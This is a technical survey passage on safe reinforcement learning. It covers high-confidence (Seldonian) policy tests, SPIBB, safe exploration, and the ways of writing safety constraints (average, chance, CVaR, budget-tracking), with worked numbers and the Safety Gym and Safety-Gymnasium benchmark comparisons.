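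### Selecting a policy, then testing it

A learning algorithm compares many policies, and the one that looks best on the data may have scored well by chance. A companion paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), notes that testing two policies on the same data can double the chance of accepting an unsafe one. Its algorithm uses a fifth of the episodes to choose one candidate, then tests that candidate on the rest. If the candidate's lower bound is below the threshold, the algorithm returns no policy.

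Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, turned this procedure into a general framework. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

$$\Pr\left(V_g^{\text{alg}(D)} \ge b\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $D$ is the random data set and $\text{alg}(D)$ is the policy that the algorithm returns. The requirement applies to the algorithm, so its designer has to ensure that the requirement holds for any safety signal a user may choose. The user only needs to recognise bad outcomes and set $\delta$.

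The algorithm must also be allowed to return "No Solution Found", which counts as meeting the requirement. According to UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* website, this may happen because the user asked for something impossible or for more confidence than the data can support.

The framework also covers ordinary prediction. Thomas and colleagues used records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict university grades from entrance exams. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, with a gap of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. Two Seldonian versions kept the gap within the required 0.05.

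Their reinforcement learning experiment concerned type 1 diabetes. A bolus calculator tells a patient how much insulin to inject before a meal, based on two personal settings. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can be fatal. The algorithm had to improve the settings for a simulated patient while ensuring, with 95 per cent confidence, that low blood sugar did not become more common. Its data came from days on which the settings varied at random within a range a physician might choose. Without that variation, the data would have contained no evidence about other settings.

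The algorithm chose among 27 narrower ranges of settings. Because there were so few, it tested all of them on the full data set and made each test stricter to account for the multiple tests. The threshold was the prevalence of low blood sugar under the original range, which was also unknown, so a candidate passed only if the lower bound on its safety value was at least as high as an upper bound on the original range's.

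In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned settings that made low blood sugar more common. It sometimes found an improvement after one month of data and always did after about five months. A version without the safety test always proposed a change, and with little data its proposals often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The safety test caused little delay. The version without the test became 95 per cent reliable after about 75 days of data, around the time the Seldonian algorithm began to return solutions often.

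Both algorithms increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, an outcome the safety requirement did not cover. The diabetes algorithm was only "quasi-Seldonian", because it used Student's t-test, which assumes that average weighted returns follow a bell curve. Thomas and colleagues chose the t-test because strict bounds often need too much data.

The earlier *High Confidence Policy Improvement* shows how much data such approximations can save. On mountain car, the strict bound produced a safe improvement from 900 episodes, while a bound based on bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the data, needed as few as 50. All the methods passed unsafe policies in fewer than 0.6 per cent of cases, well below the permitted 5 per cent, but the approximate ones can exceed the permitted rate on other problems. Researchers have since applied high-confidence tests to language models.

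### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

If a new policy fails a Seldonian test, the designer keeps the old one. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduces SPIBB, a method that applies this fallback separately to each state and action. SPIBB counts how often each action occurs in each state in the data. Where the count is below a threshold $N$, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. It can redistribute the remaining probability among the other actions.

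For example, suppose the old policy chooses three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the data contain too few examples of the third. The new policy keeps the third at 0.2 and gives the remaining 0.8 to whichever of the first two has the higher estimated value.

The rule protects against lucky samples. A robot that has taken the short route twice has an 81 per cent chance of having seen no fall. If it has seen none, a model fitted to those two walks would rate the route as perfectly safe. Ordinary learning would act on that error, whereas SPIBB would leave the robot's use of the short route unchanged.

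The threshold here is the old policy's value minus an allowance $\zeta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy meets it for

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}} - \text{(predicted improvement)}$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. The guarantee is weak at practical settings. In a grid with 25 squares and four actions, with $V_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.95$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $N = 10$, the first term is about 180, although no policy can earn more than 1.

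The evidence for small values of $N$ therefore comes from experiments. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets for that grid and looked at the worst 1 per cent of the resulting policies. Ordinary learning improved on the old policy on average but produced disastrous policies fairly often, sometimes even from large data sets. SPIBB was almost always safe, even in its worst runs. A method that planned for the worst case everywhere did badly because its agent stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and ignored the goal.

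SPIBB helped most when the old policy was good, because mistakes then did more harm. When the old policy was poor and data were scarce, SPIBB was too cautious and ordinary learning did better. In a simulated helicopter task with neural networks, ordinary learning produced policies that were worse on average than the old one, while SPIBB improved on it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the fixed cutoff with a limit on how far the policy can change, which loosens as data accumulate, and reports better safety and average performance than SPIBB with $N = 10$.

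These experiments protected only the old policy's task return, so a separate safety signal would need its own check.

### Exploring where the lower bound is high enough

Earlier data may not exist, as for a rover that has just landed on Mars. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Wachi and Sui (2020) describe SNO-MDP, an algorithm that starts from a few states known to be safe and extends this set as it learns. It builds on SafeMDP, which Turchetta and colleagues published in 2016. Its safety constraint is state-wise, meaning that a threshold applies to the safety signal $g(s)$ at every state the agent visits.

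The agent does not know the signal in advance and can only measure it, with some noise, where it goes. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values at new points from nearby measurements, supplies an estimate and a margin of error. The estimate minus the margin is the lower bound $\underline{g}(s)$. The designer must also know a limit $M$ on how fast the signal can change with distance. A new state $s'$ can then count as safe if some state $s$ in the current safe set satisfies

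$$\underline{g}(s) - M\,d(s,s') \ge b$$

where $d(s,s')$ is the distance between them. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the signal changes by at most 0.1 per metre, and the lower bound at the edge of the safe set is 0.8. The rover can count ground up to 3 metres away as safe. If further measurements raise the lower bound to 0.9, the distance becomes 4 metres.

The rover must also be able to reach the new state and return from it through safe states, since it could otherwise get stuck on a safe ledge. To extend the set efficiently, the rover considers the states where a measurement might reveal new safe ground and measures the most uncertain one.

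SafeMDP continues until its estimates are precise throughout the region it can safely explore. SNO-MDP can stop earlier. It assumes the highest plausible reward for states that might still prove safe and the lowest plausible reward for those already in the safe set. If the best plan under these assumptions stays inside the safe set, more exploration would not be worthwhile, and the rover starts its task. Wachi and Sui prove that, with high probability, every state the rover visits in either phase meets the safety threshold.

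The proof assumes that movement is predictable and known, and that the signal is smooth. If the signal can change faster than $M$ allows, the rover may classify a cliff edge as safe. The walking robot could not use this method if its only signal were whether it fell, because a walk without a fall doesn't show how close the robot came to falling.

An average bound can also apply while the agent gathers data. In *SaVeR*, Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024) choose test episodes to estimate a new policy's task value as accurately as possible, while keeping the tests' total safety value above a set fraction of what a trusted policy would achieve. If the trusted policy is the detour and the fraction is 0.95, the robot can take the short route on at most half of its test walks. They also prove that in some problems no strategy can both stay within such a limit and gather data efficiently.

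### Long episodes, changed conditions and repeated tests

Importance weighting works poorly over long episodes. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions at random and the new one is deterministic. Only one old episode in 1,024 matches the new policy for ten steps, and only about one in a million does for 20. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that the data these methods need can grow exponentially with episode length. SPIBB's error allowance grows only in proportion to the planning horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ for a fixed $V_{\max}$, but its theory requires a finite number of states.

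Other methods avoid multiplying the ratios. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) considers all the action-value functions consistent with the data at the chosen confidence level and takes the lowest policy value among them. This method is efficient because it assumes that the value function is smooth in a particular sense, so the bound can be invalid if that assumption is wrong. *CoinDICE* (2020) obtains its bounds from an optimisation that corrects for how often the two policies visit each state and action. Problems with a single decision, such as the robot's fork, involve only one ratio. For these, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020) obtained tighter lower bounds than the main competing methods in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*.

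In practice, many researchers accept approximate confidence levels. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic and that people use normal approximations instead. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) describes the strict bound of Thomas and colleagues as unusable in fields such as robotics, where data are scarce. A safety case that relies on these approximations should not describe its confidence level as guaranteed.

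Even a strict bound applies only to the conditions under which the data were collected. If the robot passes its 59 walks on a dry floor, the operator has no evidence about a wet one. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* warns that its guarantees become approximate when the environment changes over time, and that advertisers often retrain their policies every day for this reason. A robot with worn joints would also need new tests.

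Repeated testing weakens the guarantee too. An operator who restarts the count after every fall will eventually see 59 clean walks in a row even on the short route, after about 5,000 walks on average. If a designer submits 20 policies that are all just below the threshold, each with fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 per cent. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* gave an upper bound of $2\delta$ on the chance of accepting any unsafe policy over $k$ rounds. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the bound to $k\delta$. A designer who plans 20 tests can keep the overall risk at 5 per cent by allowing each a risk of 0.25 per cent, which raises the number of clean walks needed per test from 59 to 117.

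## Whether a bound on an average is safe enough

Tetteh and Fleming test simulated robots with an average cost limit of 25 per episode. One robot could meet this limit by incurring a cost of 25 in every episode, and another by incurring 250 in one episode out of ten and nothing in the rest. Both would have a safety value of −25, the average cost with its sign reversed, but few operators would call them equally safe.

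A bound on the average cost also limits how often bad episodes happen. By Markov's inequality, a robot with an average cost of 25 can incur a cost of 250 or more in at most 25/250, or 10 per cent, of its episodes. To lower that figure to 1 per cent, the designer would have to reduce the average limit to 2.5, which would also rule out a harmless robot that incurs a cost of exactly 3 in every episode. Critics of average bounds would rather constrain the bad episodes directly.

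### Seven ways to write the requirement

Wachi and colleagues list seven common forms of safety constraint, which the table gives with costs converted to safety signals. The signal $g_h$ at step $h$ lies between −1 and 0, so the thresholds $b$ are zero or negative. "Always" means with probability 1.

| Form | Requirement | Plain meaning | An algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Expected total | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_h \gamma^h g_h] \ge b$ | The total is acceptable on average | CPO |
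| 2. Unsafe states | $-\mathbb{E}[\sum_h \gamma^h \mathbf{1}_{s_h \text{ unsafe}}] \ge b$ | Visits to unsafe states are few on average | Recovery RL |
| 3. Joint chance | $\Pr(\text{all } s_h \text{ safe}) \ge 1-\delta$ | Most episodes have no unsafe step | CCDP |
| 4. Expected step | $\mathbb{E}[g_h] \ge b_h$ for all $h$ | Each step is acceptable on average | OptLayer |
| 5. Certain total | $\Pr(\sum_h \gamma^h g_h \ge b) = 1$ | The total is always acceptable | Sauté RL |
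| 6. Certain step | $\Pr(g_h \ge b) = 1$ for all $h$ | Every step always meets one fixed threshold | SNO-MDP |
| 7. Certain step, changing threshold | $\Pr(g_h \ge b_h) = 1$ for all $h$ | Every step always meets its own threshold | MASE |

Ono and colleagues applied chance-constrained dynamic programming (CCDP), a planning method, to robotic space exploration in 2015. OptLayer and MASE enforce limits at individual steps, and MASE allows the limit to change during an episode, as a speed limit does along a road.

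Some of these forms convert exactly into others. Form 2 is form 1 with a signal of −1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, and form 6 is form 7 with a constant threshold. Form 5 becomes form 7 if the agent tracks how much more cost it can incur before reaching the limit.

Wachi and colleagues also convert form 1 into form 4 by setting the limit at each step to the expected remaining budget under the policy. That limit depends on the policy, so the designer can't set it in advance. Suppose an episode has two steps and a total cost budget of 1. One policy uses the whole budget on the first step and another uses it all on the second. Fixed limits of 1 per step allow both policies, but they also allow a policy that incurs a cost of 1 on each step, which exceeds the budget. Fixed limits of 0.5 per step rule out both of the original policies, even though each stays within the budget.

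Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *MDPO* that a policy can meet a limit on total cost while breaking a limit on each step, or the reverse. If episodes last 100 steps and the limits are 25 in total and 0.5 per step, a policy with a single step of cost 1 and no other costs meets only the total limit, while a policy that costs 0.4 on every step meets only the step limit. Their method trains simulated robot hands under both limits. It stores the highest cost so far in the state and counts only the amount by which a new step exceeds it, so these amounts add up to the highest step cost of the episode. It then bounds the expected value of that highest cost, so a few episodes can still contain a very bad step.

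### From expected violations to the chance of any violation

Form 3 converts only approximately. Boole's inequality puts the probability that at least one of several events happens at no more than the sum of their probabilities. If $N$ is the number of unsafe steps in an episode, then

$$\Pr(N \ge 1) \ \le\ \sum_h \Pr(s_h \text{ unsafe}) \ =\ \mathbb{E}[N]$$

Each unsafe step adds exactly 1 to the count, so the chance of any unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. Keeping that expected number at or below $\delta$ therefore also keeps the chance of any unsafe step at or below $\delta$.

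For an episode of 100 steps with an independent risk of 0.001 on each, the bound is 0.1 and the true probability is $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 0.095. With a risk of 0.05 per step, the bound is 5, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The exact relation shows when this happens:

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \Pr(N \ge 1) \times \mathbb{E}[N \mid N \ge 1]$$

The bound is too high by a factor equal to the average number of unsafe steps in an episode that has any. If a robot falls in 1 per cent of its episodes and then lies on the ground for 50 steps, the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, which is 50 times the chance of a fall. A designer who used the bound to guarantee at most a 1 per cent chance of a fall would have to allow no more than one fall in 5,000 episodes. Counting only the first unsafe step makes the bound exact, because $N$ is then never more than 1.

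Discounting causes the opposite error. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted count for 100 steps at a risk of 0.001 is about 0.063, below the true probability of 0.095. The designer would think the robot safer than it is. Multiplying the discounted count by $\gamma^{-(n-1)}$ for an episode of $n$ steps restores a valid bound, but the factor is 2.7 for 100 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000.

In tasks that never end, a bound on discounted cost need not limit the long-run average cost, as Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) note in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that incurs no cost for 500 steps and then a cost of 1 on every step forever has a discounted cost of only 0.66, although its long-run average cost is 1 per step.

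### Training on the probability itself

An algorithm can also train directly on the probability that a whole episode is safe, without using Boole's inequality. Chen and colleagues derive the gradient for this in their 2023 paper on probabilistic constraints. The safety part of the update uses only episodes in which every step was safe, and it makes all the actions in them more likely. A second version makes the gradient less noisy by replacing the later part of the episode with an estimate of the chance of staying safe.

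They also limit how much task value the indirect route can lose. For an episode of $n$ steps and a tolerated failure chance of $\delta$, the loss is at most

$$\lambda\,\delta\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

where $\lambda$ is the multiplier for the stricter, Boole-based requirement on the fraction of safe steps. With $\lambda = 40$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $n = 100$, the loss is at most 1.98. A smaller $\delta$ does not always reduce it, because the multiplier may rise as the requirement becomes harder to meet.

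In one experiment, the target was for a simulated spacecraft to keep to a speed limit throughout 95 per cent of its landings. An agent with no constraint did so in 84.3 per cent of landings, and an agent with a constraint on the average did so in 89.0 per cent. The two versions of the direct method reached 93.3 and 95.3 per cent.

The direct method also did better on two tasks in Safety Gym. When steering a simulated car, it earned a return of 14.6 with a safety score of 99 per cent, compared with 7.9 and 89 per cent for the average constraint. On the other task, its return was only slightly higher (6.8 against 5.6, each with a standard deviation of about 6). The methods used different learning algorithms in Safety Gym, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference.

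### Carrying the remaining budget

An agent can guarantee that an episode never exceeds its cost limit by tracking the budget it has left. If $c_h = -g_h$ is the cost at step $h$ and the budget starts at $B_0 = -b$, the rule is

$$B_{h+1} = \frac{B_h - c_h}{\gamma}$$

Since costs are never negative, the total stays within the limit exactly when no step's cost exceeds the budget remaining at that step. Dividing the budget by $\gamma$ at each step accounts for discounting. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that starts with a budget of 25 and incurs no cost for 100 steps then has a budget of about 68. Discounting therefore lets the agent incur much more undiscounted cost late in an episode than early on.

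Sauté RL, introduced by Sootla and colleagues in 2022, adds this budget to the state. As Yu, Bae and Lee describe it, the reward stays the same unless the budget falls below zero, when it becomes infinitely negative. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then solve the problem. Memory matters here because the safe action depends on how much of the budget the agent has already used, whereas under an average bound memory does not improve the best achievable value.

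Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, use a finite penalty instead. If an episode's total cost exceeds the limit, they subtract $\lambda$ times that total from the return. An infinite $\lambda$ gives a strict limit on every episode. To keep the share of episodes over the limit at or below $\alpha$, it is enough that

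$$\lambda \ge \frac{\text{best task value with no limit} - \text{best task value with a strict limit}}{\alpha \times \text{cost limit}}$$

Suppose the two task values are 10 and 6, the cost limit is 25 and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The formula gives 3.2. A policy that never exceeds the limit earns 6 and incurs no penalty, so the best policy under the penalty can lose at most 4 on average to penalties. Each episode over the limit loses more than $3.2 \times 25 = 80$, so at most 4/80, or 5 per cent, of episodes can exceed it.

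The penalty is sufficient but may be stricter than necessary. A fixed penalty for each episode over the limit produces the best policy for some allowed violation rate, but the designer can't always get the rate they want, as with the walking robot's penalty per fall.

Yu, Bae and Lee adapt the idea to tasks that never end. Their agent tracks its accumulated shortfall and receives a penalty that rises with it at a limited rate. In finite problems, the total violation over $T$ steps grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 over a million steps, compared with 10,000 for the best earlier efficient method. Safe steps can still offset unsafe ones, so the guarantee applies to the long-run average.

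### How bad the worst episodes are

A chance constraint limits how many episodes miss a threshold, but not by how much. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) also accounts for the size of the miss. For a chosen share $\alpha$, it is the average safety return over the worst $\alpha$ of episodes. The table compares three robots with the same average.

| Cost pattern | Average safety return | Episodes below −25 | Average of worst 10% | Average of worst 2.5% |
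|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in every episode | −25 | 0% | −25 | −25 |
| 250 in one episode in 10 | −25 | 10% | −250 | −250 |
| 1,000 in one episode in 40 | −25 | 2.5% | −250 | −1,000 |

A chance constraint that allows 5 per cent of episodes to fall below −25 accepts the robot that sometimes scores −1,000 and rejects the one that sometimes scores −250. Requiring the worst 2.5 per cent of episodes to average at least −300 rejects the first robot and accepts the second. This second constraint uses CVaR, the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes. With $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the worst episode. If the CVaR for a share $\alpha$ meets a threshold, at most that share of episodes can fall below the threshold, so a CVaR constraint also guarantees the corresponding chance constraint.

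For a safety return $G$, CVaR can be computed as

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(G) = \max_z\left\{z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(z - G,\,0)\right]\right\}$$

For the robot that sometimes incurs a cost of 250, setting $z = -25$ gives an expected shortfall of $0.1 \times 225 = 22.5$. Dividing this by $\alpha = 0.1$ gives 225, and subtracting that from $z$ gives $-25 - 225 = -250$.

Jiang and colleagues use the name CVaR for a limit on this expected shortfall below a fixed threshold. That measure hardly distinguishes the two risky robots, whose shortfalls are 22.5 and 24.4. A designer who sees "CVaR" in a paper should therefore check which quantity the algorithm limits.

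### Budgets when outcomes are random

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) combines a cost budget with reachability analysis. For each state and action, its method estimates $Q_c^*(s,a)$, the lowest expected future cost the agent can achieve after taking that action. The agent may choose only actions whose estimated cost is within its remaining budget.

Subtracting each cost from the budget works when outcomes are certain, but it can leave the agent with no permitted action when they are random. Suppose the budget is 0.5 and an action with no immediate cost leads with equal probability to a state with no further cost or to one with an unavoidable cost of 1. The expected cost is 0.5, so the rule permits the action. If the agent reaches the second state, however, the unavoidable cost exceeds its remaining budget of 0.5.

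Their solution adjusts the budget for luck. With $V_c^*(s')$ for the lowest expected cost from the next state and $B$ for the current budget, the new budget is

$$B' = V_c^*(s') + \frac{B - Q_c^*(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

With no discounting, the agent in the example receives a budget of 1 in the bad state and 0 in the good one. It always has a permitted action, and its expected cost stays within the original budget, but the total cost is twice that budget in half of its episodes. Tracking a budget therefore does not by itself guarantee a limit on the cost of every episode.

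The method can also be stricter than an ordinary average bound. At the walking robot's fork, the budget is 0.05 and the short route has an expected cost of 0.10. The rule therefore forbids the short route, while the average bound lets the robot take it half the time.

Brahmanage and Kumar trained their agents on recorded data from 38 simulated tasks. The average cost was within the limit on all 38, and their method beat every competing method on 16. Each task's average covers 20 episodes for every combination of three training runs and three cost limits. On one navigation task the average cost was 0.79 times the limit with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some results were far above the limit.

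They also trained an agent on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait. In crowded test scenes, the human captains came within 555 metres of another ship in 30 per cent of cases. The agent did so in 26 per cent and reached its destination in 88 per cent. Another method had close encounters in only 11 per cent of cases, but it never reached the destination. The other ships followed their recorded paths and could not react to the agent, so the results may not hold in real traffic.

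### Certifying a probability

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, use the remaining budget to bound the probability that an episode exceeds its cost limit. For each state $s$, budget $B$ and step $h$, a table stores the probability $q$ that the policy will overspend. If the policy takes action $a$, then

$$q(s,B,h) = \sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\;q(s',B',h+1)$$

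where $B'$ is the budget after paying for the action. The probability is 1 if the budget runs out. Lu and Yi round budgets down and costs up, so that rounding can only make a policy look less safe.

The transition probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates them from samples and uses the most harmful values consistent with the data. The same samples serve to check every policy. For a finite problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the method needs on the order of

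$$\frac{SA}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2} + \frac{1}{\rho^2}\right)$$

samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss of task value, measured against the best policy whose violation probability is at least $\rho$ below the limit. The first term in the brackets gives the usual amount of data for a problem without constraints, and the second gives the cost of certifying safety. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the two are equal when $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\rho = 0.01$.

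Chance constraints therefore need not require much more data than constraints on an average, but they still require much more computation. The theorem assumes a planner that can find the best certified policy, and McMahan's hardness results make it unlikely that an efficient planner exists for every problem. The theorem also assumes that each action can lead to only a few possible next states.

Lu and Yi compared their chance constraint with a bound on the average strict enough to guarantee the same violation probability. In a synthetic problem, an agent chose between a safe and a risky action in each of eight states, and was allowed to exceed its cost limit in at most 13 per cent of episodes. With plenty of data, the chance constraint gave a return of 4.400, close to the best possible 4.404, while the bound on the average gave 3.908. With 1,000 or fewer samples for each state and action,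 neither method could certify any policy.

The difference was much smaller for a battery on a 14-node model of a power grid. The chance constraint gave a return of 4.46376, and the average bound gave at most 4.45525, even when the true probabilities were known. However, the chance-constrained method found the best policy in all 60 trials with 5,000 samples for each state and action, while the average bound returned no policy with 10,000.

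Some tasks require success as well as safety. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) require the agent to reach a target without entering an unsafe state, with probability at least $p$ and at the lowest cost. They define a reach-avoid probability certificate as a function that never exceeds the true probability of success. The simplest one gives each successful episode a value of $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the number of steps taken to reach the target, and each failed episode zero.

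This certificate is valid because $\gamma^T$ is never above 1, but it gives lower values to policies that take longer to succeed. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p = 0.5$, it cannot certify a policy that always reaches the target in 69 steps. Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the average of $\gamma^T$ over successful episodes. This makes the estimate more accurate, but its trained version is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

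On two simulated tasks, agents trained with the new method reached the target in 78 and 89 per cent of episodes, compared with 62 and 74 per cent for an earlier method with the same amount of training. The experiments used $p = 0.5$, so the new method's success rates were well above the requirement.

### The price in task reward

Replacing an average limit with the same limit on every episode can lower the best achievable task value but never raise it. Wachi and colleagues note that requirements that hold with probability 1 usually lower reward. For the walking robot, ruling out falls loses 2 of the 8 points. But a designer who wants to limit the chance of a bad episode should compare constraints that give the same guarantee. In that comparison, Lu and Yi's average bound yielded about 11 per cent less reward than the chance constraint in the synthetic problem and 0.2 per cent less on the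 power grid.

Cost also rises unevenly as safety increases. On a hopping robot with random errors in its movements, Pan and colleagues got high success rates at moderate cost when $p$ was between 0.1 and 0.7. Between 0.8 and 1, the cost rose sharply while success improved only slightly.

In the same study, Sauté RL and a CVaR method did badly on tasks where every step had a cost, and their agents sometimes hardly ever reached the target. Average constraints worked better on these tasks. The costs mostly measured effort, and an average is often the right quantity to limit for effort. Pan and colleagues also set the limit to the average cost of their own agents. Such a limit leaves no room for ordinary variation when it applies to every episode, so the comparison puts the strict methods at a disadvantage.

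A fairer test would use the same tasks and learning algorithm for every form, and tune each to the same guarantee before comparing task reward. It would also report the whole distribution of safety returns. The 180 episodes behind each of Brahmanage and Kumar's averages are too few for this, since a disaster that occurs once in 200 episodes would have a 41 per cent chance of not appearing. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the disaster rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 episodes without a disaster.

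The choice also depends on how harm adds up in the application. An average suits motor wear or energy use if ten small amounts do as much harm as one amount ten times as large. The probability of a failure is more relevant for a collision that ends a robot's working life. CVaR is more useful for overloads on a power line, where the damage may grow faster than the overload. An electric car that must not run out of charge between stations needs a limit that holds on every trip.

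## Whether trained policies keep to the bound in practice

A neural network has to learn to satisfy the constraint, whichever form the designer chooses. The proofs behind most training algorithms assume access to the policy's exact safety value or an unbiased estimate of it. In practice, the algorithm estimates this value from a limited sample of episodes, often using a second network trained on them.

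### Why a trained policy can miss the threshold

Small samples can make the algorithm underestimate or overestimate a policy's cost. Suppose it estimates the average cost from a batch of 30 episodes before each update, and the limit is 25. A robot that incurs a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 40, and no cost in the others, meets the limit exactly. But 47 per cent of its batches contain no bad episode, so the estimated cost is zero and the algorithm trains the robot for more task reward. The remaining batches have an average cost of at least 33, which the algorithm treats as a violation.

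A safety critic smooths out some of this noise but introduces its own errors. In *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) review methods that use a learned critic to replace or adjust unsafe actions, and conclude that imperfect critics lead to violations in all of them. Some of these methods also use a linear approximation of the critic to find a safe action quickly, which adds a second error.

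Learners also tend to pick actions whose safety they overestimate. Suppose ten actions in a state each have a true safety value of 0.94, just below a threshold of 0.95, and the critic's estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. Each action has a 31 per cent chance of being estimated above the threshold, but the chance that at least one is estimated above it is about 97.5 per cent. If that action also earns a high reward, training makes the agent choose it more often, and the agent has to try it many times to discover the mistake.

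An agent that learns only from recorded data cannot make that discovery. In *Divide and Conquer*, Zhu, Ying and Wei attribute inaccurate value estimates in this setting partly to training that treats safe and unsafe states alike. Their method learns deliberately pessimistic safety values and uses them to decide which states are safe. It tries to maximize reward in those states and to leave all others at the lowest cost. They tested it on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, after training it only on recorded data.

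Failures also become rarer as a policy improves. If a robot fails once in 1,000 episodes, an algorithm needs about 3,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a learner with neither a model of its surroundings nor stored past experience has to keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them. Zhao and colleagues agree with García and Fernández that an agent without prior knowledge cannot be guaranteed to stay safe throughout training.

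### Safety Gym

Early papers on constrained training used different tasks and measures of success, which made their results hard to compare. OpenAI built *Safety Gym* (2019) to standardise them. Its 18 constrained tasks combine three simulated robots (a point, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged machine called Doggo) with three jobs (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two densities of obstacles. The obstacles include danger zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. Their layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

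In Ray and colleagues' experiments, each step with an unsafe contact has a cost of 1, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the average cost per episode may not exceed 25. Many later studies kept this limit.

Their baseline was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that here ignored the costs. They compared it with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier, with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) both with and without a multiplier, and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO). The table gives averages over the 18 tasks as a percentage of PPO's result. Excess cost is how far the final policy's average cost exceeds 25.

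| Algorithm | Task return | Excess cost | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109% | 113% | 100% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |

If PPO had an average cost of 125 on some task, these ratios would put CPO at about 84 and PPO-Lagrangian at about 28. This ranking reversed the earlier finding of Achiam and colleagues that CPO kept closer to its limit than multiplier methods. Ray and colleagues attributed the change to approximation errors in CPO, which mattered more on harder tasks. They also left out the learned failure predictor that gave CPO an extra margin in the original experiments, so they did not test the full method.

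The multiplier methods gained safety but lost most of the task reward. On the Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had an average return of zero and TRPO-Lagrangian about 5 per cent of PPO's return, although PPO learned to walk there. Each result comes from three training runs with hand-tuned settings.

### Safety-Gymnasium and later comparisons

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite on newer software as *Safety-Gymnasium*, added robots and tasks, and published an accompanying library of 16 algorithms. The table shows the number of tasks on which the final policy's average cost was within the limit. CPPO-PID is PPO-Lagrangian with a PID-controlled multiplier.

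| Algorithm | Navigation tasks within the limit (of 20) | Speed-limit tasks within the limit (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 5 |
| CPPO-PID | 9 | 6 |
| CPO | 8 | 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 4 |

Constraints clearly helped, but none of these algorithms met the limit on every task. They did better on the speed-limit tasks, which are less random than the navigation tasks. Some agents stayed within the limit but achieved very little. On six of the 14 navigation tasks where PPO-Lagrangian was safe, it earned less than a tenth of PPO's reward.

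How closely a trained policy keeps to its cost limit depends on the code as well as the algorithm. On one goal-reaching task, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was 50 per cent above the limit in the implementation by Ji and colleagues and 23 per cent below it in OpenAI's. On a button-pressing task, the cost of another constrained algorithm, FOCOPS, was 1.2 times the limit in Ji and colleagues' version and six times the limit in the original code. A ranking of algorithms from a single library may therefore partly reflect how well each one was programmed.

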